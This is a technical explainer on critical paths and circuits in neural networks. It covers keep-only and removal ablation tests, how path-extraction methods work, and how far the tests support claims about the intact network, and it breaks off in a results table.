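# Keep-only and removal tests of critical paths in neural networks

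## What a critical path is and how the two tests work

A neural network that classifies images passes each picture through a stack of layers, computes one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The layers contain thousands or millions of components, and one way to explain a particular prediction is to find the few that matter to it. A critical path is a small set of components, spread across the layers, that supposedly carries the network's decision on one input or one class. Some papers call it a "critical pathway" or "datapath". Critical paths have practical uses. Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, trained a detector of adversarial images (pictures altered slightly to fool a network) on the paths those images take. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, used paths to measure how thoroughly a set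 of test inputs exercises a network.

Researchers usually test such a path by ablation, which means overwriting a component's activation so that it no longer responds to the input. In a keep-only test, the experimenter ablates everything outside the path and checks whether the prediction survives. In a removal test, the experimenter ablates the path, leaves everything else intact and checks whether the prediction fails. A path that passes the keep-only test is called sufficient, and one that passes the removal test is called necessary. It is easy to read too much into both terms, because they describe how a damaged network behaves, while the claim about the path concerns the undamaged network.

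### Units, activation patterns and paths

Most of the networks in this literature use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Apart from a change of letters, the notation here is that of Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. Layer k takes the activations of the layer below, forms weighted sums, adds a constant to each and applies ReLU:

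aₖ = ReLU(Wₖ aₖ₋₁ + bₖ), with a₀ = x, the input.

A final weighted sum turns the top layer into class scores. On any given input, some ReLU units output a positive value and the rest output exactly zero. The activation pattern records which units are on and which are off, and a unit at zero is called silent. Some papers call it dead, which is a little misleading because the same unit may be active on another image. As long as the pattern stays fixed, each ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network computes a linear function of its input plus a constant. When the pattern changes, a different linear function applies.

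A unit is what an ablation keeps or removes. In an ordinary layer, it is a single neuron. In a convolutional network, where small filters slide over the image, it is usually a whole output channel, the grid of values that one filter produces. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for using channels. Neurons in one channel share their weights and so detect the same feature at different places, and searching over channels takes far less computation than searching over millions of neurons.

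A path is a mask m with one entry per unit, 1 if the unit is on the path and 0 if it is not. Despite the name, it is rarely a single chain. Xie and colleagues, for example, use a set of neurons for each layer. A path may belong to one image or to a class. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes a few class-specific neurons that direct the information flow for each class.

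Papers differ on what makes such a mask *critical*. Wang, Su and colleagues define channels as critical if removing them, by setting them to zero, would severely damage performance, but their procedure accepts a path if keeping only that path reproduces the original top class. Cao and colleagues use only the keep-only condition, defining the datapath as the smallest subset that maintains the prediction. Xie and colleagues require that masking the path has a large effect and that masking the remainder has little. A set of units can meet one of these conditions without meeting another.

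### The ablated network

Ablation changes one line of the network's definition. Let rₖ hold the replacement values for layer k. The ablated network computes

ãₖ = mₖ ⊙ ReLU(Wₖ ãₖ₋₁ + bₖ) + (1 − mₖ) ⊙ rₖ, with ã₀ = x,

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Where the mask is 1, the unit computes its activation in the usual way. Where the mask is 0, it takes the replacement value whatever the input. Zero is the simplest choice, and the unit's average activation over some dataset is the main alternative.

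A kept unit has the same weights as before, but its activation can change because its inputs come from a layer that has been altered. Suppose two first-layer units have activations 3 and 2, and a second-layer unit computes ReLU(first − 2 · second). In the intact network, the second-layer unit outputs ReLU(3 − 4) = 0. If its second input is set to zero, it outputs 3. Ablating some units can therefore activate others that were inactive in the original run.

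Write c(x) for the class that the intact network predicts and c(x; m) for the class that the ablated network predicts under mask m. Then

- the path is sufficient on x if c(x; m) = c(x);
- the path is necessary on x if c(x; 1 − m) ≠ c(x).

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) states the same two conditions for multi-layer networks, but calls the second "circuit ablation" and reserves "necessary" for a stricter condition.

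The mask 1 − m in the removal test is the mask of the off-path units. Removing a path is therefore the same as keeping only its complement, since both overwrite the same units and produce the same output. This means a path is necessary exactly when its complement is not sufficient, and running both tests on a path amounts to running two keep-only tests, one on the path and one on its complement.

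The identity holds only if both tests use the same replacement values and every unit belongs to either the kept set or the removed set. Published experiments do not always meet these conditions. Wang, Su and colleagues multiply each kept channel by a learned factor that may be as large as 10, so their keep-only run is not equivalent to any plain removal run. Other studies leave some parts of the network outside the mask. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody. The right next word is "Mary". The researchers looked for a circuit, which is the usual name for an extracted subnetwork in work on language models and plays the role of a critical path. They ablated only attention heads, the components that move information between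 word positions. They left the model's other main layers in place, although the model could not do the task when they knocked out all of those layers after the first. A circuit that passes such a test has been shown to be sufficient only with the parts that were never ablated still in place.

Language-model papers also use "sufficient" for a weaker test, activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. If copying a few activations from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt brings the behaviour back, those activations were sufficient to *restore* it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), which surveys the method, gives a made-up example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace" and raises the score of "Prize". Pasting in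 the later neuron's activation is enough to bring back "Prize", because that activation already includes the information the head supplied. The same neuron, kept alone, would fail a keep-only test because it would have to compute its activation from replacement values.

### A network of three units

Take three units with activations h1 = 3, h2 = 2 and h3 = 1, and two classes with the scores

A = 2·h1 + h2 and B = h2 + 3·h3.

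The intact network gives A = 8 and B = 5, so it predicts A. The following runs use zero as the replacement value.

| Units kept | Units removed | Score A | Score B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | none | 8 | 5 | A |
| h1 | h2, h3 | 6 | 0 | A |
| h2, h3 | h1 | 2 | 5 | B |
| h1, h2 | h3 | 8 | 2 | A |
| h3 | h1, h2 | 0 | 3 | B |

The path {h1} passes both tests because the network still outputs A when only h1 is kept and outputs B when h1 is removed. The path {h1, h2} also passes both. The path {h3} fails both, since keeping only h3 gives B and removing it leaves A as the top output. The last two rows of the table apply to both {h1, h2} and {h3} because keeping only one of these paths is the same as removing the other (the complement identity).

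The gap A − B determines the prediction. Unit h1 adds 6 to the gap, h3 subtracts 3, and h2 adds nothing because it raises both scores equally. The set {h1, h2} therefore passes both tests even though h2 doesn't affect the prediction, and neither test can detect that h2 is unnecessary. Unit h3 does affect the gap, but it fails both tests because it is the only unit in the network that favours B.

### Four possible outcomes

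Each test has two results, so a path can end up in one of four places.

| Keep-only run | Removal run | Simplest reading |
|---|---|---|
| prediction survives | prediction fails | sole route |
| prediction survives | prediction survives | redundant route |
| prediction fails | prediction fails | incomplete route |
| prediction fails | prediction survives | irrelevant units |

Logic gates explain the two middle rows. If a later unit fires when either of two inputs is active (an OR gate), keeping only one input is enough to make it fire, but removing that input doesn't stop it because the other remains. Each input on its own is a redundant route. If the later unit needs both inputs (an AND gate), keeping only one is not enough, and removing either one stops the unit from firing. Each input on its own is then an incomplete route. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two gates to argue that sufficiency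 and necessity do not imply each other.

Both cases occur in real networks. Cao and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and extracted two about equally good datapaths for one picture of a deer. Each contained a different channel that detected the deer's head. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) provides an example of an incomplete route. It examines how four language models of up to about four billion parameters handle the difference between living and non-living things, and its units are edges, the connections between components. A score for how much of the original behaviour remains fell below 0.1 in all four models when the 20 highest-ranked edges were ablated. However, the sets of edges that suffice for the behaviour are often large, so a small set can be necessary without being sufficient.

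Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyze networks that combine AND and OR gates with a third kind, the ADDER, which sums its inputs. The smallest set that does best at the keep-only test contains every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. For the removal test, the smallest such set contains every input of the OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate. A search that keeps shrinking a path as long as the prediction survives will therefore discard all but one input of every OR gate. The remaining path is then liable to fail the removal test, which would reflect the search method more than the units it found.

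A path's outcome determines its complement's outcome. If a path is a sole route, its complement is irrelevant. If a path is redundant or incomplete, its complement is the same. In the three-unit network, this puts {h2, h3} in the "irrelevant" row, even though h3 changes the gap between the classes by 3. "Irrelevant" can therefore mean only that the decision stays the same without these units.

The claim that a path is the "sole route" is also less certain than it sounds. In the strict sense of Adolfi and colleagues, a set of units is necessary if it shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit in the network, so that no route avoids it. A removal test checks only whether the complement as a whole is sufficient. The two notions agree if sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that adding units to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. In that case, if the whole complement is insufficient,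 so is every smaller set inside it, and the complement contains no alternative route.

Monotonicity is not guaranteed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves it for a demanding version of the keep-only test, in which the circuit must match the network over a whole range of inputs and a suitably broad range of replacement values. A toy network in the paper shows how badly monotonicity can fail without these conditions. Six nodes feed an exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. With two binary inputs x1 and x2, the first node carries x2, the second and third carry x1, the fourth and fifth carry the exclusive-or of x1 and x2, and the sixth is always 0. The output is x2. Keeping only the first node still gives x2, and removing it fixes the output at 0. Keeping only the second and fourth nodes also gives x2, and removing both also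 fixes the output at 0. These two sets share no nodes, yet each passes both tests, so the tests give no basis for choosing one as the sole route.

When monotonicity holds, it creates a different problem, because any set that contains a path passing both tests will also pass both. The largest such set is the entire network, which *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

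### Scores

Over many inputs, yes-or-no results turn into rates. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which the ablated network's highest-scoring class matches that of the intact network. The inconsistency rate of Xie and colleagues is the remainder:

inconsistency rate = |{x in X : c(x; m) ≠ c(x)}| / |X|,

where X is the set of inputs. Both measures compare the network with itself and ignore the true label, so a path for a wrong prediction counts like any other. A good path should have a low inconsistency rate when the experimenter masks everything else and a high one when the experimenter masks the path. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, with paths that took up 13.3 per cent of each layer on average, Xie and colleagues report rates of 1.5 and 100 per cent.

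Agreement on the top class is weak evidence if the path was chosen for that agreement. Wang, Su and colleagues keep a path only if it preserves the top class, and use the full network when no path does. Top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet photographs is therefore 70.79 per cent both with and without ablation. The selection rule did not constrain top-5 accuracy, which fell from 89.99 to 88.54 per cent with ablation. For paths chosen this way, the removal test is the one that could have failed.

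Circuit papers mostly prefer graded scores. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, start from a quantity such as the gap between the score of the right answer and that of a wrong one. Let d(P) be this gap, averaged over a dataset, when only the set P is kept. Let d(N) be its value for the intact network and d(∅) its value when every unit is ablated. Then

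faithfulness score = (d(P) − d(∅)) / (d(N) − d(∅)),

and the completeness score is the same formula with the complement of P in place of P. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 1 and a completeness score of 0. The subtraction matters. A network with all its units ablated still predicts something, and on inputs of that class even an empty path would pass a bare keep-only test.

In the three-unit network, d(N) is 3 and d(∅) is 0. Both {h1} and {h1, h2} give a gap of 6 when kept and −3 when removed, so both have a faithfulness score of 2 and a completeness score of −1. They pass the yes-or-no tests but miss the ideal on both scores because they leave out h3, the unit that supports B. The set {h1, h3} has perfect scores, even though h3 fails both tests by itself and removing the set produces a 2 to 2 tie. The yes-or-no tests favor units that support the decision, while the graded scores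 favor sets that reproduce the full balance of units for and against it.

The two scores add up to 1 in this example, as they always do when the units' contributions to the gap are additive. One score then determines the other, so a second ablation adds no information about the gap. Reporting both scores is worthwhile because the sum can differ from 1. It rises above 1 when either half of the network is enough on its own (with a pure OR gate it reaches 2) and falls below 1 when each half needs the other.

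Papers in this area use terms loosely and set different thresholds. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) calls a circuit necessary if ablating it lowers performance, which is a much easier condition to meet than making the prediction fail. According to Chen and colleagues, "completeness" originally required the circuit and the full model to behave alike after every possible further knockout inside the circuit, but later papers tested only a single removal because nobody can sample all those knockouts. "Faithfulness" in circuit papers generally means the keep-only score, but it can also mean how well a path describes the computation that the intact network performs. The keep-only score is evidence about faithfulness in this broader sense, though how good that evidence is remains disputed.

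### A surviving prediction and the path the network used

Suppose the network makes the same prediction when only the units on a path are kept. Concluding that the intact network used this path requires assuming that the kept units do roughly what they did before the ablation. The prediction alone cannot confirm this, because many different computations can produce the same prediction. A classifier with ten classes, for example, has only ten possible predictions.

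Khakzar and colleagues raise this objection to paths chosen by searching for the smallest set of units that preserves the response. They argue that such a set need not be critical, since it can contain units that were silent on the original input and became active only because the procedure removed others, as in the ReLU(3 − 4) example. Such a path would still pass the keep-only test, but they call it an artificial construct because it does not reflect how the network originally encoded the picture.

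A circuit can also match the network on sampled inputs but not on other inputs close to them. Hadad and colleagues extracted circuits from image classifiers by the ordinary method, removing units one at a time for as long as the class scores on sampled inputs stayed within a set tolerance of the originals. They then used a verification program to determine whether each circuit stayed within that tolerance for every input in a small neighbourhood of the samples. On CIFAR-10, 46.5 per cent of the circuits did, and on TaxiNet, another standard benchmark for verification, 9.5 per cent did. Keeping scores within a tolerance is stricter than keeping the same top class, so a circuit that failed this check would not necessarily fail a keep-only test. Still, most of the circuits failed close to the inputs used to find them, which suggests that they had not captured how the network computes its answer.

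## How critical paths are extracted

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in the original version of *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that choosing the units with the highest activations can mislead, because a strongly active unit may have little to do with the prediction, especially when a picture contains a second object that is easy to recognize. Some of the methods in use instead search for a small set of units that still produces the network's answer when everything else is ablated. Others score every unit by its contribution to the answer in the intact network and keep the units with the highest scores. Search methods run the keep-only test as part of finding a path, so the paths they return have already passed it, while scoring methods don't run the test and may return paths that fail it.

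### Distillation Guided Routing

Khakzar and colleagues state the search problem in a general form:

minimize L(f(x), f(x; m)) over all masks m with at most κ ones,

where f(x) is the full network's output, f(x; m) is the ablated network's output, L measures the difference between them and κ is the largest path size allowed. Cao and colleagues pose nearly the same problem, with a penalty on the size of the set in place of a fixed limit. Nobody can try every mask. VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, has about 4,000 channels and so about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ masks.

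Distillation Guided Routing, the method of Wang, Su and colleagues, gets around this by replacing the on/off mask with adjustable gates. A gate λ is a non-negative number that multiplies all the activations of one channel. For a single image, the method looks for the gates Λ that

minimize −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ Σ λ, with every λ ≥ 0,

where pᵢ is the probability that the full network assigns to class i and qᵢ is the probability from the gated network. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The second term is an L1 penalty, which adds up the gates and so pushes them towards zero. The true label does not appear, so the method also works on wrong predictions. The procedure runs as follows.

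1. Set every gate to 1 and record the class that the full network predicts.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective, move the gates one step downhill, and clip them to the range from 0 to 10.
3. Run the gated network. If it predicts the recorded class and the objective is the lowest so far, save the gates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until 30 steps are complete, always on the same image.
5. Return the saved gates. If no gated version kept the top class, set all gates back to 1, so that the "path" is the whole network.

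The path consists of the channels whose gates exceed a threshold, such as zero. On VGG-16, it contains an average of 13.5 per cent of the channels.

That figure depends on the settings as well as on the network. If a channel has no effect on the output, only the penalty changes its gate. With the published values (γ = 0.05, learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9) and the standard form of momentum, such a gate takes 29 of the 30 steps to fall from 1 to 0. A run of fewer than 29 steps would leave every such channel on the path at a threshold of zero. Khakzar and colleagues found that paths overlap far more with the highest-contributing units when the gates start at 1 than when they start at random values between 0 and 1.

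### Gates change the network

Multiplying a channel by λ has the same effect as multiplying every weight applied to that channel by λ. The gated network is therefore a subset of the original only if every gate is 0 or 1. Wang, Su and colleagues allow gates above 1 to compensate for how gating shifts the distribution of activations, but a gated path can then behave in ways that its channels never did in the original network.

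Suppose three channels each add 1 to the score of class A, while class B has a constant score of 2. The intact network predicts A by 3 to 2. If only the first channel is kept, A's score drops to 1 and the network predicts B. But if the first channel's gate is set to 3, A's score returns to 3 and the network predicts A again. The L1 penalty does not prevent this, because it is the same for one gate at 3 as for three gates at 1. If the first channel contributes slightly more than each of the other two, amplifying it and closing the others gives a lower penalty. The resulting path has one channel, although the intact network relied on three.

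Gates below 1 cause a different distortion. In the three-unit network from the previous section, the scores were 8 for A and 5 for B, and h3 supplied evidence for B. Closing h2 and h3 and setting the gate on h1 to 0.5 gives scores of 3 and 0. The difference is still 3, so the class probabilities are unchanged, even though the gated network has lost h3's evidence for B and compensated by weakening h1's evidence for A.

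Thresholding the gates gives an ordinary mask, which defines a subset of the original network. However, step 3 tests the gated network, and no step tests the subset with its gates reset to 1. In the three-channel example, the gated path passes the keep-only test but the plain subset fails it.

### Learned on/off masks

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use masks that stay strictly on or off. They trained small language models on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero, then extracted a circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Their units are very fine-grained: single neurons, single attention channels, and single reads from or writes to the activations that pass from layer to layer. Each unit i has a parameter τᵢ between −1 and 1, and its activation becomes

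x̃ᵢ = H(τᵢ) · xᵢ + (1 − H(τᵢ)) · x̄ᵢ,

where H(τ) is 1 if τ is positive and 0 otherwise, and x̄ᵢ is the unit's average activation over the training data. Mean ablation is thus built into the search. The training objective is

cross-entropy on the task + c · (number of units switched on),

with c setting the price of a unit.

H is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it. Gao and colleagues keep the step in the forward pass but substitute the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when they compute gradients. After training, they use bisection to find the number of units at which the circuit's loss equals a target, usually 0.15. Finally, they rescale and shift the circuit's output scores to improve its calibration, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled in general. This adjustment gives the circuit a little of the freedom that it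 would get from gates above 1. A circuit that gets the answers right but with too little confidence can reach the target loss after rescaling, without any change to its units.

At every target loss, these masks gave much smaller circuits than a baseline that picked the units with the highest gradient-based scores. The size result is fair, but the comparison judges both methods by the loss that only the masks were trained to reduce.

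Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, adapts the method to vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers, and extracts one circuit per class. Two of the changes concern faithfulness. Gao and colleagues train against the correct completion, so a circuit gains by being right where the model is wrong. Zhang trains instead against the model's own decision on whether an image belongs to the class:

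minimize the average of CE(zᵐ(x), y(x)) + λ Σ σ(mᵢ),

where zᵐ(x) holds the masked model's score for the class and the score of its strongest rival, y(x) is 1 if the full model predicts the class and 0 otherwise, and σ is a smooth function between 0 and 1, so that the last sum approximates the number of kept units.

The other change deals with LayerNorm, an operation in transformers that divides a layer's activations by their overall scale. Ablating units shrinks that scale, so the division enlarges the remaining activations, and a few units can make up for the missing ones. Gates above 1 permit the same amplification, but LayerNorm produces it even without gates. Zhang limits this amplification by dividing by the larger of the masked model's scale and the full model's scale on the same image.

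### Tracing back from the predicted class

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, avoid optimization altogether. Their "effective path" begins at the output neuron of the predicted class and works backwards. For a neuron p on the path with value n_p, before ReLU, the method picks the smallest set K of inputs such that

Σ w_kp · n_k ≥ θ · n_p, summed over k in K,

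where n_k is the activation of input k, w_kp is the weight from k to p and θ is a share between 0 and 1, by default 0.5. To find K, one sorts the inputs by weight times activation and takes them from the top until they reach the required share. The selected inputs join the path, and the same step applies to each of them, layer by layer, down to the image. In a convolutional layer, only the inputs inside the neuron's receptive field (the patch that its filter covers) compete for selection.

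In the three-unit network, score A is 8, of which h1 contributes 6 and h2 contributes 2. With θ = 0.5, the path must account for at least 4, so it includes only h1. With θ = 0.8, it must account for at least 6.4, so it includes both. h3 is never included, whatever the value of θ, because tracing starts from A and h3 contributes only to B. The smallest set never includes an input whose product is zero or negative. This excludes silent units, but it also excludes any input that lowers a neuron's value from the path through that neuron, however much the input matters to the result.

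This procedure doesn't guarantee that the network still predicts the same class when it keeps only the path. The selected inputs supply at least half of a neuron's value if they have their original values. In a keep-only run they don't, because some of their own inputs have been removed too. Even in the best case, with no negative weights or bias terms, the guaranteed share of the original value halves with each layer and is below a thousandth after ten layers.

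The method is faster than Distillation Guided Routing. Qiu and colleagues measured 1.4 seconds per image against 106 seconds on AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, and 68 seconds against 406 seconds on the deeper ResNet-50.

### Scoring by relevance and contribution

The effective path treats all the neurons it has selected alike, so an input that barely qualified gets traced back as thoroughly as one that dominated. Xie and colleagues use a method that keeps track of amounts, called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score g(x) of the predicted class and distributes that score backwards over the units of each layer, in the simplest version in proportion to weight times activation. The total stays the same at every layer:

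Σᵢ Rᵢ = g(x),

where Rᵢ is the relevance of unit i and the sum covers one layer. A unit with positive relevance supports the predicted class and one with negative relevance counts against it. The critical decision path takes the units with the largest positive relevance in each layer until

Σ Rᵢ > α · g(x), summed over the selected units.

On a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, α = 1 selected 33.8 per cent of the units in each layer on average. A subset of the units is enough because some relevances are negative, so the positive ones add up to more than g(x) and not all of them are needed to reach it.

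Khakzar and colleagues begin from the effect of removing one unit. Write Φ(x) for the response to explain, such as a class score. Measuring the change in Φ when unit j is set to zero takes a separate run for every unit, so they estimate it from the gradient:

cⱼ = |aⱼ · ∂Φ/∂aⱼ| ≈ |Φ(x) − Φ(x; aⱼ ← 0)|.

This score, called NeuronMCT, comes from a single run of the network. The estimate is good if the response changes linearly as the unit is turned down, but it can fail badly if the response saturates. Suppose Φ = min(a, 1) and a = 3. A small change in a has no effect on Φ, so the gradient and the score are both zero, although setting a to zero would lower Φ from 1 to 0.

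Their second score, NeuronIntGrad, handles this case by averaging the gradient as the activation grows from zero to its actual value:

cⱼ = aⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂Φ(t·aⱼ; x)/∂aⱼ dt.

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 afterwards, which gives the correct score of 3 · ⅓ = 1. Khakzar and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 steps. The scores within a layer add up to the change in Φ when the whole layer is set to zero, so scores from different layers are on the same scale. This lets the researchers rank all units in the network together and keep, say, the top 10 per cent, whereas Xie and colleagues fill a quota in each layer. Both scores are zero for a silent unit.

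The path depends on the choice of response as well as the choice of score. In the three-unit network, activation times gradient gives h1, h2 and h3 values of 6, 2 and 0 if the response is score A, and 6, 0 and −3 if it is the gap A − B. NeuronMCT takes absolute values, so on the gap it ranks h3 above h2, and a path of two units would be {h1, h3}.

All these scores describe units one at a time, which can hide a good deal. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, score whole chains, each with one neuron per layer. They move the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the actual image. The contribution of a chain i₀, i₁, …, i_L is

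C = ∫₀¹ (∂A_{i_L}/∂A_{i_{L−1}}) · … · (∂A_{i₁}/∂A_{i₀}) · (∂A_{i₀}/∂t) dt,

where A is a neuron's activation and t runs from the baseline to the image. The contributions of all chains add up to the change in the output, and those of the chains through one neuron add up to that neuron's contribution. The number of chains grows exponentially with depth, but a search that always expands the most promising partial chain found the strongest ones in a network with about 10²⁸ of them.

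In a classifier of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a neuron that was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for 3, because strong positive and strong negative chains running through it cancelled out. A method that ranks units by net contribution would leave this neuron off the path.

### From single images to classes

A path for one image says little about how the network recognizes cats in general, so several papers merge the paths of many images. On/off paths merge easily. Qiu and colleagues take the union over all correctly classified training images of a class:

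P_c = ∪ P(x), over those images x,

which means that a neuron or connection belongs to the class path if it belongs to the path of even one image. Gates from Distillation Guided Routing do not merge this way, since the same channel may have a gate of 0.3 on one image and 4 on the next.

A union of paths can only grow as images are added, so any connections that an unusual image adds stay in it. Even so, when Qiu and colleagues merged the paths of every class, the result contained only 13.8 per cent of the connections in a small digit classifier and 17.2 per cent in VGG-16. In Inception-v4, another image classifier, it contained 41.7 per cent.

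Xie and colleagues add a filter. They group training images by predicted class, represent each path as a list of zeros and ones, and sort the lists into k clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar lists together. Within a cluster C, each unit u gets the weight

w_u = (number of images in C whose path contains u) / (number of images in C),

and the merged path keeps the units with w_u > β. A threshold of zero would give the plain union, while a threshold close to 1 keeps only what nearly all images share.

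Clustering helps keep the filter from discarding units that only some of a class's images rely on. Suppose half of the cat images rely on one unit and the other half on another. Without clustering, each unit has a weight of 0.5, so β = 0.6 discards both, and the merged path might work for no cat image. With two clusters, each unit has a weight of 1 in its own cluster and is kept. The plain union would also keep both units, but adding units to a path that passes the keep-only test can make it fail, so a union of passing paths may fail too.

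Other methods select a class path directly and have nothing to merge. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* multiplies each filter's average activation on a class by the size of its gradient for that class. It keeps the top 10 per cent of filters in each of the last six convolutional layers and all filters in the earlier ones, and it sets the added constants in the final layer to zero because the old values no longer suit the reduced network. Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, learn one set of gates per class. Their objective, averaged over images, is

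BCE(σ(f_c(x)), σ(f_c(x; Λ_c))) + γ · (L1 norm of Λ_c),

where f_c is the score for class c, σ turns it into a probability and BCE is the cross-entropy for a yes-or-no question. Each pass through the data uses 1,000 images of the class and equally many of other classes, so the gates must preserve the network's rejections as well as its detections. The masks of Gao and colleagues and of Zhang are also shared across all inputs from the start.

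### Which objectives already contain the keep-only test

| Procedure | What selects the units | Keep-only test in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation Guided Routing | match to the full network's output, sum of gates | yes |
| Class gates | match to the full network's yes-or-no output, sum of gates | yes |
| Learned on/off masks | task loss or match to the model's decision, number of units | yes |
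| Effective path | share θ of each neuron's value | no |
| Critical decision path | share α of the relevance in each layer | no, but the test helps to set α |
| Neuron contribution | activation times gradient, or its integral | no |
| Complete Path Contribution | integrated product of gradients along a chain | no |

For the first three rows, the search returned the path because it passed the keep-only test, so passing is not independent evidence that the path is the right one. In Distillation Guided Routing, the fallback to the whole network fixes the agreement rate at 100 per cent, so the share of images that needed the fallback would be more informative. Likewise, when a search looks for circuits with a loss of 0.15, finding one shows only that a circuit of that size can reach that loss.

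Testing a path on new inputs makes the test somewhat more independent of the extraction, but this only works for paths that cover many inputs. Zhang trains each class circuit on training images and evaluates it on separate validation images, where a circuit that had merely fitted the training set could do badly. A set of gates learned on one photograph can't be checked this way, because it has no other inputs to be tested on.

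The relevance scores behind the critical decision path are computed without ablation, but Xie and colleagues recommend choosing α, β and k by running the keep-only and removal tests on the training data and taking the values with the best results. This is circular, but much less so than training thousands of gates. They consider only 48 combinations (four values of α, four of β and three of k), too few to tailor a path to each image.

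Contribution scores have a similar problem with the removal test. NeuronMCT estimates how removing a single unit changes the response, so a path made of the highest-scoring units contains units whose removal should matter. If the prediction fails when all of them are removed together, that is partly because of how they were selected. Failure is not guaranteed, because the scores don't directly measure whether another class overtakes the predicted one. But the selection method makes the keep-only test harder to pass than the removal test for these paths, while the reverse is true for paths found by a search.

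## The view that passing both tests shows the path carries the decision

Researchers who run both tests usually treat passing both as evidence about the intact network. Xie and colleagues conclude from their ablations that critical paths are closely tied to the network's internal decision logic, and Gao and colleagues call their circuits both necessary and sufficient for the model's behaviour. This is an inference to the best explanation. If a tenth of the units can reproduce a prediction without the rest, and the rest cannot reproduce it without that tenth, the simplest explanation is that the tenth produces the prediction in the intact network.

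Each test makes up for a weakness of the other. A redundant route can pass the keep-only test but not the removal test. Units that every decision depends on, as edge detectors in the first layer might be, could pass the removal test, but they would fail the keep-only test because they could not identify the right class by themselves. Luck is also an implausible explanation, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a network that had lost all information about the picture would repeat its original answer about once in a thousand attempts. Anyone who denies that the path carries the decision has to explain how units with a different function recover the right class on thousands of pictures.

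The strength of this argument depends on whether the path could have failed the tests. If the extraction method already made the path likely to pass one test, the result on the other is more informative.

### Paths for single images

Removal is the informative test for Distillation Guided Routing, which learns an adjustable gate for every channel. Wang, Su and colleagues ran it on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. Using the original VGG-16, without gates, they set the channels on each photograph's path to zero, starting with those with the largest gates. Zeroing the top 1 per cent of the path lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84 points, from 70.79 to about 37 per cent. This removed 0.13 per cent of all channels, or five or six out of about 4,200. Zeroing the whole path left accuracy close to zero.

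The search did not reward channels whose removal would damage the prediction, so the damage from removing five or six of them is good evidence that the gates identified something important. The collapse after removing the whole path is weaker evidence, because a full path has about 570 channels and losing that many might ruin a prediction whichever channels they were. Only a comparison with random channels can rule this out.

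In their supplementary material, Wang, Su and colleagues repeat the keep-only experiment on two more networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. The selection rule fixes top-1 accuracy, so the table gives top-5 accuracy. The last column shows how many channels remain under a simpler method, which repeatedly drops the 2 per cent of channels with the weakest activations and stops when the next drop would change the predicted class.

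| Network | Top-5, full network (%) | Top-5, path only (%) | Channels on the path (%) | Channels left by simpler method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 89.99 | 88.54 | 13.5 | 88.8 |
| AlexNet | 78.65 | 77.21 | 22.4 | 88.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.58 | 89.14 | 12.0 | 72.3 |

Top-5 accuracy is not an independent check, because the search optimises for a match with all of the network's class probabilities, not just the highest. On VGG-16, the simpler method could usually drop only the weakest 11 per cent of channels, while the learned paths did without 86 per cent. This may be because it matters a great deal which channels are kept, as a supporter of critical paths would say. But the gates could also amplify the remaining channels, which the simpler method could not do, and the simpler method had to stop at the first change of class even if a smaller set would have restored the prediction.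 The results don't separate these explanations. The ResNet-50 test is also limited because the gates acted only on the outputs of the network's 16 blocks and left the layers inside each block whole.

The supplement describes the removal results for both networks as similar to those for VGG-16, with severe losses after removing small fractions of the path.

Keep-only is the harder test for a path that comes from relevance scores. Xie and colleagues ran both tests on five image classifiers, zeroing units and counting the training images whose predicted class changed. SADL-1 and SADL-2 are small convolutional networks, MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and SVHN a set of photographed house numbers. The table shows the setting they adopted for each network.

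| Network and data | Share of each layer on the path (%) | Changed, path removed (%) | Changed, rest removed (%) | Changed, top fifth of path removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1, MNIST | 12.8 | 95.8 | 1.9 | 99.1 |
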